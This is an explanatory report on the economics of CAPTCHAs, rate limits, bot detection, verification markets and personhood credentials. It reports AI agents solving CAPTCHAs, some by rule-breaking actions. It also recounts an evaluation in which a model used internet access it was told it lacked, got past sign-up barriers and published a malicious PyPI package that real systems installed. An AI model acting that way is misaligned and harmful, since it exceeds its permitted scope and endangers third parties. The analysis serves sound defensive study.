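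Hidden scoring lets most honest visitors through without any effort, while visitors who look suspicious face a puzzle or are refused. As in Liu and Camp's scheme for email, an honest person with a bad score faces the same burden as an abuser. Another widely used system, Cloudflare's Turnstile, avoids image puzzles. United Nations University says it relies on browser checks and cryptographic puzzles.

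### The price of a human solution

In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama and colleagues (2010) studied CAPTCHA-solving services by acting as both customers and workers. A customer's program sent the service a picture of the puzzle, a worker typed the answer, and the program submitted it to the website. The cheapest services charged about $1 per thousand solutions, and some workers received as little as 50 cents per thousand, which is 18 cents an hour at ten seconds per puzzle.

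The researchers therefore treated a CAPTCHA as a small fee. It keeps out abusers who earn less than the fee and reduces the load on more expensive defences, but it can't protect anything valuable on its own. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, solving one for every message would have cost the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign $1,000 per million messages, while the campaign earned $7.86 per million. But email providers usually require a CAPTCHA when someone opens an account. A spammer who paid a tenth of a cent to pass it would earn that back after about 127 messages.

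Human solving services seem to charge more for today's puzzles. Drawing on earlier measurements, *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts their price at 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge ($5 to $20 per thousand) and their first-attempt accuracy at 80 to 90%. Even if customers also pay for wrong answers, a correct answer costs at most 2.5 cents on average.

### General-purpose models as solvers

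Wang and colleagues gave 378 puzzles of 18 types to seven models from 2025 that can interpret images. The puzzles came from real services and synthetic collections. The models answered offline, so no website was scoring their behaviour.

With clear instructions, the best model, GPT-5, solved 60.7% of the CAPTCHAs at the first attempt, and the average across models was 43.4%. The models averaged more than 40% on eleven types of CAPTCHA, which mostly involved recognising objects or matching pictures. They averaged less than 20% on six other types, which included adding up dice, clicking icons in a set order, and placing a dot at the end of a winding path.

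An abuser can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

This is 78% when *p* is 40%, and 94% when *p* is 60%. With unlimited attempts, the cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. For GPT-5, this was less than 10 cents on the easier types. The six hard types cost 10 to 100 times as much. They needed two to ten attempts per success, compared with one or two for the easier types, so part of the cost difference presumably comes from longer reasoning on each attempt.

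GPT-5 often understood the hard puzzles but could not carry out the solution precisely. In one path puzzle, it described the route correctly, then clicked more than 700 pixels from the right place. In a dice puzzle, it added its counts for each panel correctly, but the counts were wrong, so it reported 92 instead of 69. Wang and colleagues used this weakness to redesign an easy puzzle that asks for a particular animal. Adding precise placement and hidden counting cut the strongest models' success rate from over 95% to zero.

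These rates are rough because there were only about 21 puzzles of each type. A model that fails all 21 could still have a true success rate of 13%, enough for an abuser with unlimited retries. Models may also be getting better at the hard types. *COGNITION* found that GPT-5 clicked icons in the right order 10% of the time. On a similar task a few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 56% of the time, although the puzzles and test conditions were different.

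That later result comes from *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight agents on ten simulated types of CAPTCHA. Each agent had to find the puzzle on a web page, click or drag as needed, and submit the answer. *HLL* then made the test harder by adding clutter to the page, making some of the puzzles more difficult, and accepting correct answers only when the agent's recorded actions fitted the way the puzzle should be solved.

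| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten types, clean page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Ten types, cluttered page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder versions of five types | 62% | 24% | 37% |
| Eight types, answer only | 88% | 71% | 66% |
| The same eight types, actions also checked | 24% | 45% | 26% |

Checking the actions reduced success far more than clutter did and changed which model came first. Claude Opus 4.6 often reached the right answer through clicks or drags that broke the rules. The rules were the researchers' own, though, and commercial systems may check different things. A 24% success rate is also a weak barrier if failures carry no penalty, because an agent then needs about four attempts per pass instead of slightly more than one, which raises the cost less than fourfold. Limiting retries, or counting each failure against the visitor's score, would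 make the same check much more expensive to pass.

The other agents did much worse, and four of the eight scored 35% or less on a clean page. But an abuser needs only the best agent. All eight were older than the leading models of late 2026, so current rates are probably higher.

### Solvers without a fee per puzzle

Abusers don't have to pay a model provider for each answer. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) built a solver for CAPTCHAs that use grids of street photographs. The solver runs on the attacker's own hardware and improves with use. It correctly identified 85.4% of images across 16 categories, such as buses, bridges and crosswalks.

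This is the accuracy for each image, not the chance of passing a whole puzzle, which commonly has nine images. If the solver had to classify all nine correctly and its errors were independent, it would pass about 24% of the time. The actual pass rate should be higher, because the solver only has to decide whether each image shows the requested object, which is easier than choosing the right category out of 16.

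The computation is very cheap. The solver takes 4 milliseconds per image for about 70% of challenges and 225 milliseconds per image for the rest, so nine images take about 0.6 seconds on average. On a GPU rented at $2 an hour, that would cost roughly 0.04 cents. Even if only one attempt in four succeeded, a pass would cost about 0.15 cents, excluding the cost of the browser and an internet connection that the site does not block.

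Salman and Bicakci also examined a common countermeasure, in which the website alters its images slightly to cause errors in the solver. The alterations reduced the accuracy of the solver's faster component from 83% to zero. Retraining that component on labels from the slower one raised its accuracy to 65%. In a simulated year in which the website changed its alterations every month, the solver recovered each time without human help. A defender who relies on this method has to keep making new alterations, each of which works only temporarily.

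Some software also passes reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles on live websites in two to three seconds, faster than most people, according to United Nations University.

### Whether AI has lowered the price

The table compares the costs. Its figures for two earlier solvers based on language models come from Salman and Bicakci. The one that cost 2.4 cents passed 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types and took a median of 22 seconds.

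| Way of solving | Cost per solution |
|---|---|
| Cheapest human services in 2010, distorted text | 0.1 cents |
| Human services, recent estimate | 0.5 to 2 cents |
| Earlier language-model solvers | 2.4 cents; 3 to 13 cents |
| GPT-5, easier types | under 10 cents |
| GPT-5, six hard types | 10 to 100 times as much |
| Solver on rented hardware, one pass in four attempts | about 0.15 cents |

When researchers made these measurements, people were generally cheaper than large general-purpose models, but that may no longer be true. If the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a solution that cost 10 cents in late 2025 would cost 1 to 2 cents a year later. Wang and colleagues report that commercial services have begun combining AI with human labour, perhaps because small specialised solvers are already cheaper than people for common puzzles.

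An abuser will use whichever solver is cheapest for a given puzzle. If a site replaces its photo puzzles with dice puzzles that cost $1 each to solve with a model, the abuser can send them to a human service for perhaps 2 cents each, so the abuser's cost rises only to 2 cents per puzzle. Harder puzzles can stop AI from pushing the price below the cost of human labour, but they can't raise it much above that cost unless they also take people longer to solve.

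A charge of 2 cents still matters for some kinds of abuse. If a site closes an account after ten messages, the CAPTCHA adds 0.2 cents to the cost of each, far more than bulk advertising earns per message. That added cost would make almost no difference for a phishing email worth 32 cents.

### Detecting agents by their behaviour

Hidden scoring could avoid this limit, because a worker at a solving service can supply an answer but may not be able to make the visit look convincing. There is little independent evidence on how well hidden scoring detects AI agents.

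Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five systems, including the company's own product, Proof of Human. Bots attempted tasks such as filling in a registration form or writing a review. The systems identified between 33% and 87% of the bots, and Roundtable's product identified the most. The two that relied mainly on the device and network, FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile, identified the fewest. Systems that also examined behaviour did better, since bots tend to click with perfect precision and type at an unnaturally steady pace.

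Roundtable designed the test and sells the winning product, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The test ran only 150 sessions on each system, and ten repetitions of the same bot on the same form provide less information than ten different bots. Only a third of the sessions involved AI agents. The rest used simple scripts or browser automation tools, so a system could miss every agent and still score 33% by catching every simple script.

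The test did not measure how often the systems mistook people for bots, so a system that flagged everyone would have scored 100%. If a site has 100,000 genuine visitors a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, a thousand people a day face a puzzle or can't get in.

If each attempt has an independent chance of escaping detection, a system that catches 87% of attempts raises the cost per success by a factor of 7.7, while one that catches 33% raises it by a factor of 1.5. But an agent that evades a system once may evade it every time. The bots in this comparison used their default settings, and Roundtable acknowledges that a determined attacker could do better. According to Rutgers University, observers had already seen OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent pass Cloudflare's check for human visitors in 2025.

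Some of the protection came from agents refusing to attempt a CAPTCHA, as many did. Roundtable counted those refusals as successes for hCaptcha, a competing system that shows puzzles to suspicious visitors, though most agents could easily solve the puzzles when they tried. Refusals are least effective against abusers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse or pay a solving service. They may still block someone using an ordinary assistant to book an appointment.

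### What CAPTCHAs cost people

In the largest recent study of how people solve CAPTCHAs, Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 participants solve a total of 14,000. Ticking a box took three to five seconds, typing distorted text took nine to 15, and choosing images from a grid took 15 to 32, depending on the system and the setting. Accuracy on image grids ranged from about 71% to 81%. Some of the solvers described above are faster and more accurate than the participants.

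At the average American wage of about 58 cents a minute, the 20 seconds someone spends solving a CAPTCHA are worth 19 cents. An abuser pays 2 cents or less for the same solution, so each puzzle costs an honest user roughly ten times as much, or more. Abusers need far more solutions, but requiring more puzzles per action still hurts honest users first.

Some people can't solve the puzzles however long they spend. Blind people can't see the images, so many sites offer a recording of letters or numbers spoken over noise, but people who are both deaf and blind can use neither version. Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, found that audio versions took people 28 seconds on average, compared with 10 for visual ones. Three people who heard the same recording all gave the same answer only 31% of the time, compared with 71% for the visual puzzles.

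CAPTCHA tasks that still defeat AI, such as precise placement, ordered clicking and counting in a cluttered picture, are also hard for people with poor eyesight or shaky hands. A designer who adds them to stop a model may exclude more people than the old puzzle did, while an abuser can send the puzzles to a service whose human workers don't have these difficulties.

Hidden scoring spares most disabled people the puzzle, but it may mistake them for bots. Someone who dictates text or navigates a page with a keyboard produces unusual typing patterns and few mouse movements, which a system trained on typical visitors could flag. If the system then shows an image puzzle as a second chance, a blind visitor again faces a test they cannot see. Personhood credentials, which prove that someone is a real person without a puzzle, are one proposed alternative.

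CAPTCHAs have also trained people to follow whatever instructions appear in a verification box. Rutgers University notes that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in 2024 that a hacking group with links to Russia had used fake CAPTCHA boxes to install malware.

### An agent delayed at a sign-up page

A barrier that an agent eventually passes may still take a lot of its time. Anthropic published a detailed example in September 2026. In a cybersecurity exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a fictional company. The evaluators told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The agent decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so it needed an account there.

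The agent took 1,881 actions. It committed to the plan before action 70 and began looking for an email address soon afterwards, but it did not publish the package until about action 1,400. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions bot protection on the registration page but gives more attention to the search for an email address and a phone number. According to the report, the agent tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, and all of them failed. It then found an email provider that did not require a phone number.

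The sign-up barriers delayed the agent, but it still got its account and published the package. PyPI removed the package less than an hour later, after fifteen real systems had installed it.

That delay mattered because the agent had limited time. Its session ended while it was preparing another malicious package, which it might have finished if it had spent less time on the account. An operator with no time limit would have lost mainly tokens. If 1,300 actions cost a cent each, the account would have cost $13, and a spammer earning $7.86 per million messages would have to send about 1.7 million messages to recover that. But only the first account should cost this much. An agent can record what worked and reuse it for the next one, and an operator with a little money can buy whatever the agent could not get for free.

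An operator can also run many agents at once. If creating an account takes an hour, a hundred agents can still create 2,400 accounts a day. The delay then limits abuse only if each hour costs the operator money.

Delay is more valuable when the attacker's target is available only briefly. If a bot needs 30 extra seconds to buy concert tickets, they may sell out first. Delay can also help a site that uses the time to investigate. A site that notices hundreds of failed attempts from related addresses can block them before any succeed, whereas PyPI removed the package quickly, but only after it could already do damage.

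Websites may see less abuse even when their CAPTCHAs are beatable, because many attackers don't bother to beat them. hCaptcha reports that its customers regularly saw attack volume fall by 70 to 90% in 2026. The company has an interest in reporting a large drop, and the figure doesn't show whether the attackers gave up or moved to sites with weaker protection. The site benefits equally either way. If its staff were reviewing a thousand suspicious accounts a day, they would have only 100 to 300 to check, though the remaining attackers would probably be the ones with the most to gain.

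## Rate limits and the price of another identity

A user solves a sign-up CAPTCHA only once per account, however much they then use the account. Many platforms therefore add a rate limit, a cap on how many actions one identity may take in a given time. The identity may be an account, an internet address, a phone number or a person. Unlike puzzles and fees, a rate limit places no burden on people who stay below it. But an abuser who reaches the limit can get another identity and start again, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to get new identities.

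### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a limit is the token bucket. The server keeps a balance of credits for each identity:

1. The balance starts at a maximum, the size of the bucket.
2. Each action uses one credit.
3. Credits return at a steady rate until the bucket is full.
4. When the balance is zero, the server refuses further actions or makes them wait.

Programmers call these credits tokens, but they are unrelated to a language model's tokens. A bucket of size *B* that refills at *r* credits a day allows at most *B* + *r* × *t* actions in *t* days. If the bucket holds 10 credits and refills at 50 a day, someone can send ten messages in a minute, but no more than 510 in ten days.

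Engineers developed methods like this in the 1980s to keep networks from overloading. They work well against one client that sends too much, but an abuser with a thousand identities can send a thousand times as much, because each identity gets its own bucket.

### The price per action

Suppose an identity costs *a*, the platform allows *r* actions a day, and it bans an abuser after *T* days. The abuser gets *r* × *T* actions for the price of one identity, so each costs

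$$\frac{a}{r \times T}$$

A 30-cent account that sends 50 messages a day for 10 days sends 500 messages at 0.06 cents each, or $600 per million. That is far more than the $7.86 per million that the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned. But 0.06 cents is a trivial expense for a personalised phishing email worth 32 cents.

The platform chooses *r* and influences *T*, while *a* depends mostly on the market for accounts. Halving either *r* or *T* doubles the price per action. A lower daily limit also obstructs honest people who do a lot, such as a club secretary who writes to 200 members. Faster bans hurt honest users only when the platform bans them by mistake, so they usually leave honest users more room to act.

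The two numbers also affect each other. An abuser who sends 10 messages a day instead of 50 might escape notice for 100 days and send 1,000 messages from the same account. A platform can prevent this by banning accounts after a set number of abusive messages, however slowly they arrive. If it banned the 30-cent account after ten, each message would cost 3 cents, slightly less than the lower estimate of a phishing email's value, 3.2 cents.

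A daily limit also determines how many accounts an operation needs at once. To send a million messages a day at 50 per account, an abuser needs 20,000 accounts, which cost $6,000 at 30 cents each. If each account lasts ten days, the abuser must replace 2,000 a day, which costs $600 a day. Making so many accounts look like different people used to take a lot of labour, but agents can now do much of it.

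### What a verified account costs

Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone, partly to make extra accounts expensive. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers sell a way around this by receiving the code and passing it to the buyer.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced a daily index of the cost of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the researchers identified 17 vendors and selected the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at a time, with the other six in reserve. The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025, and the price per message if each account sends 500.

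| Country | Price of one verification | Price per message |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 0.99 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 0.65 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.05 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.02 cents |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.02 cents |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. But an abuser can often buy wherever verification is cheapest. Someone can use a Russian number to register a Facebook account that posts about an American election, and few readers will notice.

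Prices also vary by platform. Worldwide, verification cost an average of 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon. Telegram cost 89 cents and WhatsApp $1.02. Accounts on those two apps are tied to visible phone numbers, so an account meant to look local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They suspect influence campaigns drove the increases, though they can't tell from prices alone who was buying.

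These are advertised prices, and some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A buyer who paid 26 cents per attempt would spend $1.24 per working account with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms block virtual numbers, which often carry data identifying the business that issued them, while numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's.

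The price of a text-message verification also excludes the network address, any CAPTCHA and the work of setting up a profile. But one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost by selling verifications for popular services such as Facebook, then sell the remaining ones for very little. This is another form of the amortisation that Maleki and colleagues measured.

Regulation can raise these prices, but a single country has limited influence. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors suspended verification with Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. A platform could respond by refusing numbers from the cheapest countries, or by giving accounts registered with them a lower daily limit. Either measure would also penalise honest people who live in those countries.

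### Addresses borrowed from households

Many websites let visitors read without an account, so they can count requests only by internet address. A scraper can change its address by using a residential proxy, a rented connection that passes its traffic through someone's home. Its requests then look like they come from an ordinary household.

These addresses change too quickly for a site to ban many of them. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) summarises the *Resident Evil* study of five large proxy providers. Only 2.2% of the addresses had ever appeared on a public blacklist, and 90% served as proxies for about 14.5 minutes before the provider rotated them. In the formula, *T* is a few minutes, but *a* is close to zero.

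Some providers charge by the gigabyte, so switching addresses costs the scraper nothing and the formula no longer describes its expenses. If traffic costs $1 per gigabyte and a page is 100 kilobytes, the scraper pays 0.01 cents per page whether it reads a thousand pages from one address or one page from each of a thousand addresses. A tighter limit makes it switch more often but does not raise its bill.

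A rate limit on each address does little when traffic is spread across many addresses. PatronView is a database of American philanthropists with 1.5 million profile pages. Its *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that the site received 3.6 million requests on 22 April from 361,844 addresses, nearly all in China. That is an average of about ten requests per address, and a daily cap of five would still have let through up to 1.8 million. It is unclear from the log whether the addresses were household connections, but the cap would have had the same effect either way. During one week that summer, the site's statistics recorded only 5,977 page views by people, or about 850 a day.

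The owner eventually blocked all traffic from China, which helped immediately, and later blocked Vietnam and Singapore when similar traffic came from there. The site lost few readers, since about 96% of its real search traffic came from the United States. A site with an international audience could not do the same.

A site can also treat a group of addresses as one visitor. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* found that most requests in the New York water-quality group's logs kept within rate limits but together overloaded the server. Its program, Logrip, looks for behaviour that people rarely show, such as reading for more than six hours a day or returning many days in a row. It then combines neighbouring addresses into blocks and applies the same tests to each block.

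Blocking everything that Logrip flagged would have cut the group's traffic by 94%. If bots made up 80% of that traffic, the low end of the paper's estimate, Logrip would also have blocked at least 70% of the traffic from people. If bots made up 95%, the high end, it could have blocked almost no traffic from people. Grouping works best against data centres, whose addresses are next to each other. Household proxies are scattered among millions of ordinary customers, so blocking a whole group would shut out many of those customers.

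People often don't know that their devices are used as proxies. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Spur, a company that tracks proxies, found software that turns a television into a proxy in 42% of apps for LG's smart TVs and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. Cheap streaming boxes often come with such software already installed. Websites may then challenge or block the owners because of what strangers did through their connections.

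Authorities and companies have tried to reduce the supply. In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy network, affecting millions of consumer devices, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026). In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a rival that had gained customers after the first takedown. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices. In one week in June, 316 groups of attackers used connections that probably belonged to NetNut.

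Proxy companies that lose their own devices tend to buy capacity from competitors and resell it. Customers can therefore still buy proxy access after a takedown, though the price may rise while supply is short. Google's researchers conclude that lasting disruption would require action against several connected providers.

### Fraudulent accounts on AI services

AI companies also use rate limits and face customers with thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic believes they were collecting answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites the case in support of export controls, but it had access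 to the account records.

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If each account had cost 30 cents, the total would have been $7,200, or 0.045 cents per exchange. A 1,000-token answer from Claude Opus 5.5 costs 2 cents at October 2026 prices, so the accounts would have added only about 2% to the price of the answers.

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies reached it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the companies' traffic with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The trade is fairly open. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers in a Beijing office building who advertise access to Claude and ChatGPT online and forward their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

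Such a network loses almost nothing when a provider closes one account at a time, so the provider can do more damage by finding accounts that belong together. Anthropic noticed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. If a provider finds and closes a thousand 30-cent accounts at once, the operator loses $300 and the days of use they had left. The operator can make the accounts harder to connect by giving each its own payment method, address and style of request, but this raises *a*.

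### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Preprint servers have a similar problem, though most submitters are real researchers using their own names. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more papers than most before AI. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

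On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. It called the rule a stopgap while it improved its moderation tools. That month it received a record 42,152 submissions, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years.

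A cap on submissions per person blocks only the papers above the cap. Suppose 36,000 people submit 40,000 papers in a month: 35,000 people submit one each, 500 submit two and 500 submit eight. A cap of two blocks 3,000 papers, or 7.5% of the total. If AI enables another 3,000 people to write one paper each, the total returns to 40,000 without anyone exceeding the cap.

The limit also applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. At two each, five co-authors can submit ten papers a month, and an author who wants to submit eight needs three willing colleagues.

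The October record doesn't prove that the cap had no effect, since submissions might have risen further without it. The cap was also meant to limit the heaviest submitters. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks. Limiting those authors can make the queue fairer even if total submissions keep growing.

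According to Avasthi (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, so an author with several papers ready has a reason to submit only the best two. The limit gives no such incentive to someone who has generated a single poor paper. Avasthi objects that it ties the amount of science to the time moderators have, even though researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. It also leaves unusually productive researchers no room to submit more.

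The cap would be much weaker if anyone could open a second account for 30 cents. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, when previously an academic email address was enough. Endorsements are harder to buy in bulk than phone numbers, but newcomers without contacts can also find them hard to get.

### Document checks

A platform can ask for a passport or an identity card, which an abuser can't replace as easily as a phone number. Japan's prices suggest that such checks help. Even when the state checks identity only for the SIM card, verification there costs about 19 times as much as in the United States, partly because SIM cards there are expensive.

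Vendors also sell accounts that have already passed a document check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts with a separate category for accounts with verified real names, which someone had apparently taken through China's national identity check before the sale. The same report lists trusted Google advertising accounts for up to €300. A €300 account that ran for only ten days would have to earn €30 a day to break even, so a fast ban matters much more than it does for a 30-cent account.

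Document checks also put honest users at risk. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites research on American states that require websites to verify visitors' ages. One company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify ages, and it often collects face photographs, government documents and the name of the site someone wants to visit. A thief who copied those records would learn which sites people tried to visit and would have the documents needed to impersonate them.

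### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed separating the check from the website. A trusted issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

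In some designs, the proof also gives the person a different pseudonym on each site, which stays the same whenever they return. Each site can count a person's actions and ban that person, but two sites can't compare records to find out that they have the same visitor. The ban is hard to escape because the person can't simply buy another credential. In the formula, *a* becomes the price of persuading a different person to take part.

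Designers disagree about how an issuer should recognise a person. World, a private company's system, scans people's irises, and the company says it has verified about 18 million people. Idena asked everyone to take a test at the same time, so that nobody could take it twice. PACT, which the browser maker Mozilla announced in June 2026, relies on something scarce that a person already has, such as an established account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost a user, and Cambridge's phone prices support the objection for phone numbers.

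### Anonymous tokens and the Clear Human Web

Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that every European Union country must offer its residents by the end of 2026. Each wallet holds a government credential. If a person showed this credential to every website, the sites could recognise them as the same person, so in Porcelli's design only an intermediary, called the issuer, sees it. The issuer gives the person a fixed number of anonymous tokens, each of which can be used once.

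A blind signature prevents the issuer from recognising a ticket later. In the basic version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a secret number *s*. The person's browser picks a ticket number *x* and a random number *b* to disguise it. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *N*:

1. The browser sends the issuer *x* × *b*ᵉ, which looks random.
2. The issuer signs it by raising it to the power *s*. The numbers are chosen so that this gives *x*ˢ × *b*.
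3. The browser divides by *b* and keeps *x*ˢ, a valid signature on *x*.

The issuer has never seen *x* or *x*ˢ, but any website can check the signature with the public numbers. Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare and Apple use, is a web standard for sending such tokens between browsers and sites. Existing issuers give tokens to people who solve a puzzle or own a genuine device, so the tokens don't show that each holder is a different person.

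In the Clear Human Web, a person receives *k* tokens per period and spends one for each session on a site. The site rejects tokens it has already seen and limits how fast the visitor can read within a session. If a person gets 30 tokens a month and a site allows two-hour sessions at 60 pages an hour, that person can read at most 3,600 of its pages a month. To copy PatronView's 1.5 million profiles within a month, a scraper would need the tokens of about 417 people. Changing its internet address would not reduce that number.

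A person may let an agent use their tokens. The site can't tell which of them is using a token, and Porcelli doesn't want it to, since the aim is to limit how much automation each person can bring. If the agent uses up the allowance, the person has no tokens left.

One person can still exceed the limit. Current wallet designs let someone keep several pseudonyms with the same issuer, or delete one and create another. The issuer counts tokens per pseudonym, so the person can show the credential again with a new pseudonym and receive another 30. One willing person could therefore replace the 417, but would have to repeat the process 417 times. The European framework requires pseudonyms that limit this, but the current design does not support them.

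### Renting and stealing a person's allowance

Even a perfect limit of one credential per person can't stop people from renting theirs out. Porcelli cites a study of Idena by Ohlhaver and colleagues, which found that many participants had given others access to their keys, sometimes for payment. By May 2022, 23 groups controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Porcelli also cites Mehta, who found a marketplace where AI agents offer people small jobs, including credential fraud and getting past login checks, at a median price of $25.

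At $25 per person, the 417 allowances would cost about $10,400, or 0.7 cents per page. This is 70 times the assumed proxy price of 0.01 cents, which is probably enough to deter casual scraping. But each token works once on every participating site, so an abuser who used the tokens on a hundred sites would pay only 0.007 cents per page, less than the proxy price. Reusing tokens lets sites link the visits, but this loss of privacy hardly matters to a scraper.

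Malware could also steal tokens or take over a wallet. The thief gets no more than the victim's allowance, but the victim loses access until the next allowance arrives. If the victim has a lasting pseudonym, the site might ban them for what the thief did. A person allowed only one identity can't open another account after an unfair ban, as they could with ordinary accounts, so they need a way to appeal, even though the site may not know who they are.

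Porcelli's tokens make each session anonymous, which prevents permanent bans but also weakens enforcement. A site can end an abusive session, but it can't recognise the same person when they return with another token. The issuer could refuse them new tokens, but it doesn't learn about the abuse, so an abuser keeps the full allowance however badly they behave. Giving each person a separate pseudonym on each site would allow bans without revealing names, though the site could then connect all of one person's visits.

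### Privacy and exclusion

Blind signatures keep the issuer from seeing which sites a person visits, but the issuer still knows who collects tokens and when. If someone collects tokens just before visiting a site, the issuer and the site could compare times and guess who the visitor was, so Porcelli's design has browsers collect tokens in advance. Websites can also link a person's visits by IP address, unless the person uses Tor, a network that hides the address.

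A government that runs the issuer, or obtains its records, would learn which residents hold tokens, though not what they read. It could also revoke someone's credential to stop them from collecting more tokens. This power would be minor if only a few sites required tokens, but if most of the web did, a government could cut a person off from it. Porcelli acknowledges that even the ideal version of the design leaves this power in place.

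People without a European wallet, including residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable device, could not enter. A site could admit more people by accepting several issuers, but someone who qualifies with all of them could then collect an allowance from each. With five issuers that each give 30 tokens, that person's limit rises from 30 sessions to 150. The site would also have to trust every issuer, since one that hands out tokens without checking could let in any number of machines.

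## Postage, fees and refundable deposits

A platform can also charge money for an action. The fee stays the same when computation gets cheaper, whereas the tokens for an agent's average rebus attempt cost about 2.2 cents at 2025 prices and cost 0.22 cents now. Someone who hijacks a computer still has to pay the fee, unless they can also spend the owner's money.

Cheaper AI can raise the fee a platform needs to deter abuse, but only to just above what an attempt earns on average. Suppose an attempt earns 5 cents on average and costs 3 cents to write. A fee of just over 2 cents makes it unprofitable. If writing becomes free, the fee has to be just over 5 cents. After that, the platform would have to raise it only if attempts succeeded more often or each success earned more.

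### Why email postage failed

In the early 2000s, Bill Gates of Microsoft suggested that postage of a penny or less would hardly affect people who sent a few emails a day but would stop spammers who sent millions. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) describes an experiment that supports part of this. People who had to buy stamps for their emails sent fewer of them and chose recipients more carefully. However, recipients did not treat a stamp as a sign that a message was worth reading.

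A company called Goodmail tried to sell something close to postage. BetaNews' *AOL in Spat Over Certified E-Mail 'Tax'* (2006) reports that senders would pay between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message, and in return the email provider AOL would guarantee delivery and mark the message as legitimate. A million messages would have cost at least $2,500, more than 300 times what the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned per million. But payment was optional. Spammers could still send email for free and risk being caught by AOL's filter, so the fee let paying senders bypass the filter without adding a new barrier to spam.

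Nearly sixty organisations and individuals, including MoveOn.org and Oxfam America, opposed the plan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in *"Certified Mail" Allows Mass Mailers to Bypass Spam Filters* that paid delivery could leave nonprofits and small businesses with increasingly unreliable email. A provider that sells guaranteed delivery also has less reason to fix its filter's mistakes. But the Red Cross thought the service worth trying because criminals were sending fraudulent appeals to its supporters, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debate Rages Over Plan to Let Charities' Messages Bypass Spam Filters*. eWeek's *Goodmail, One Year Later* found that the Red Cross was still setting it up.

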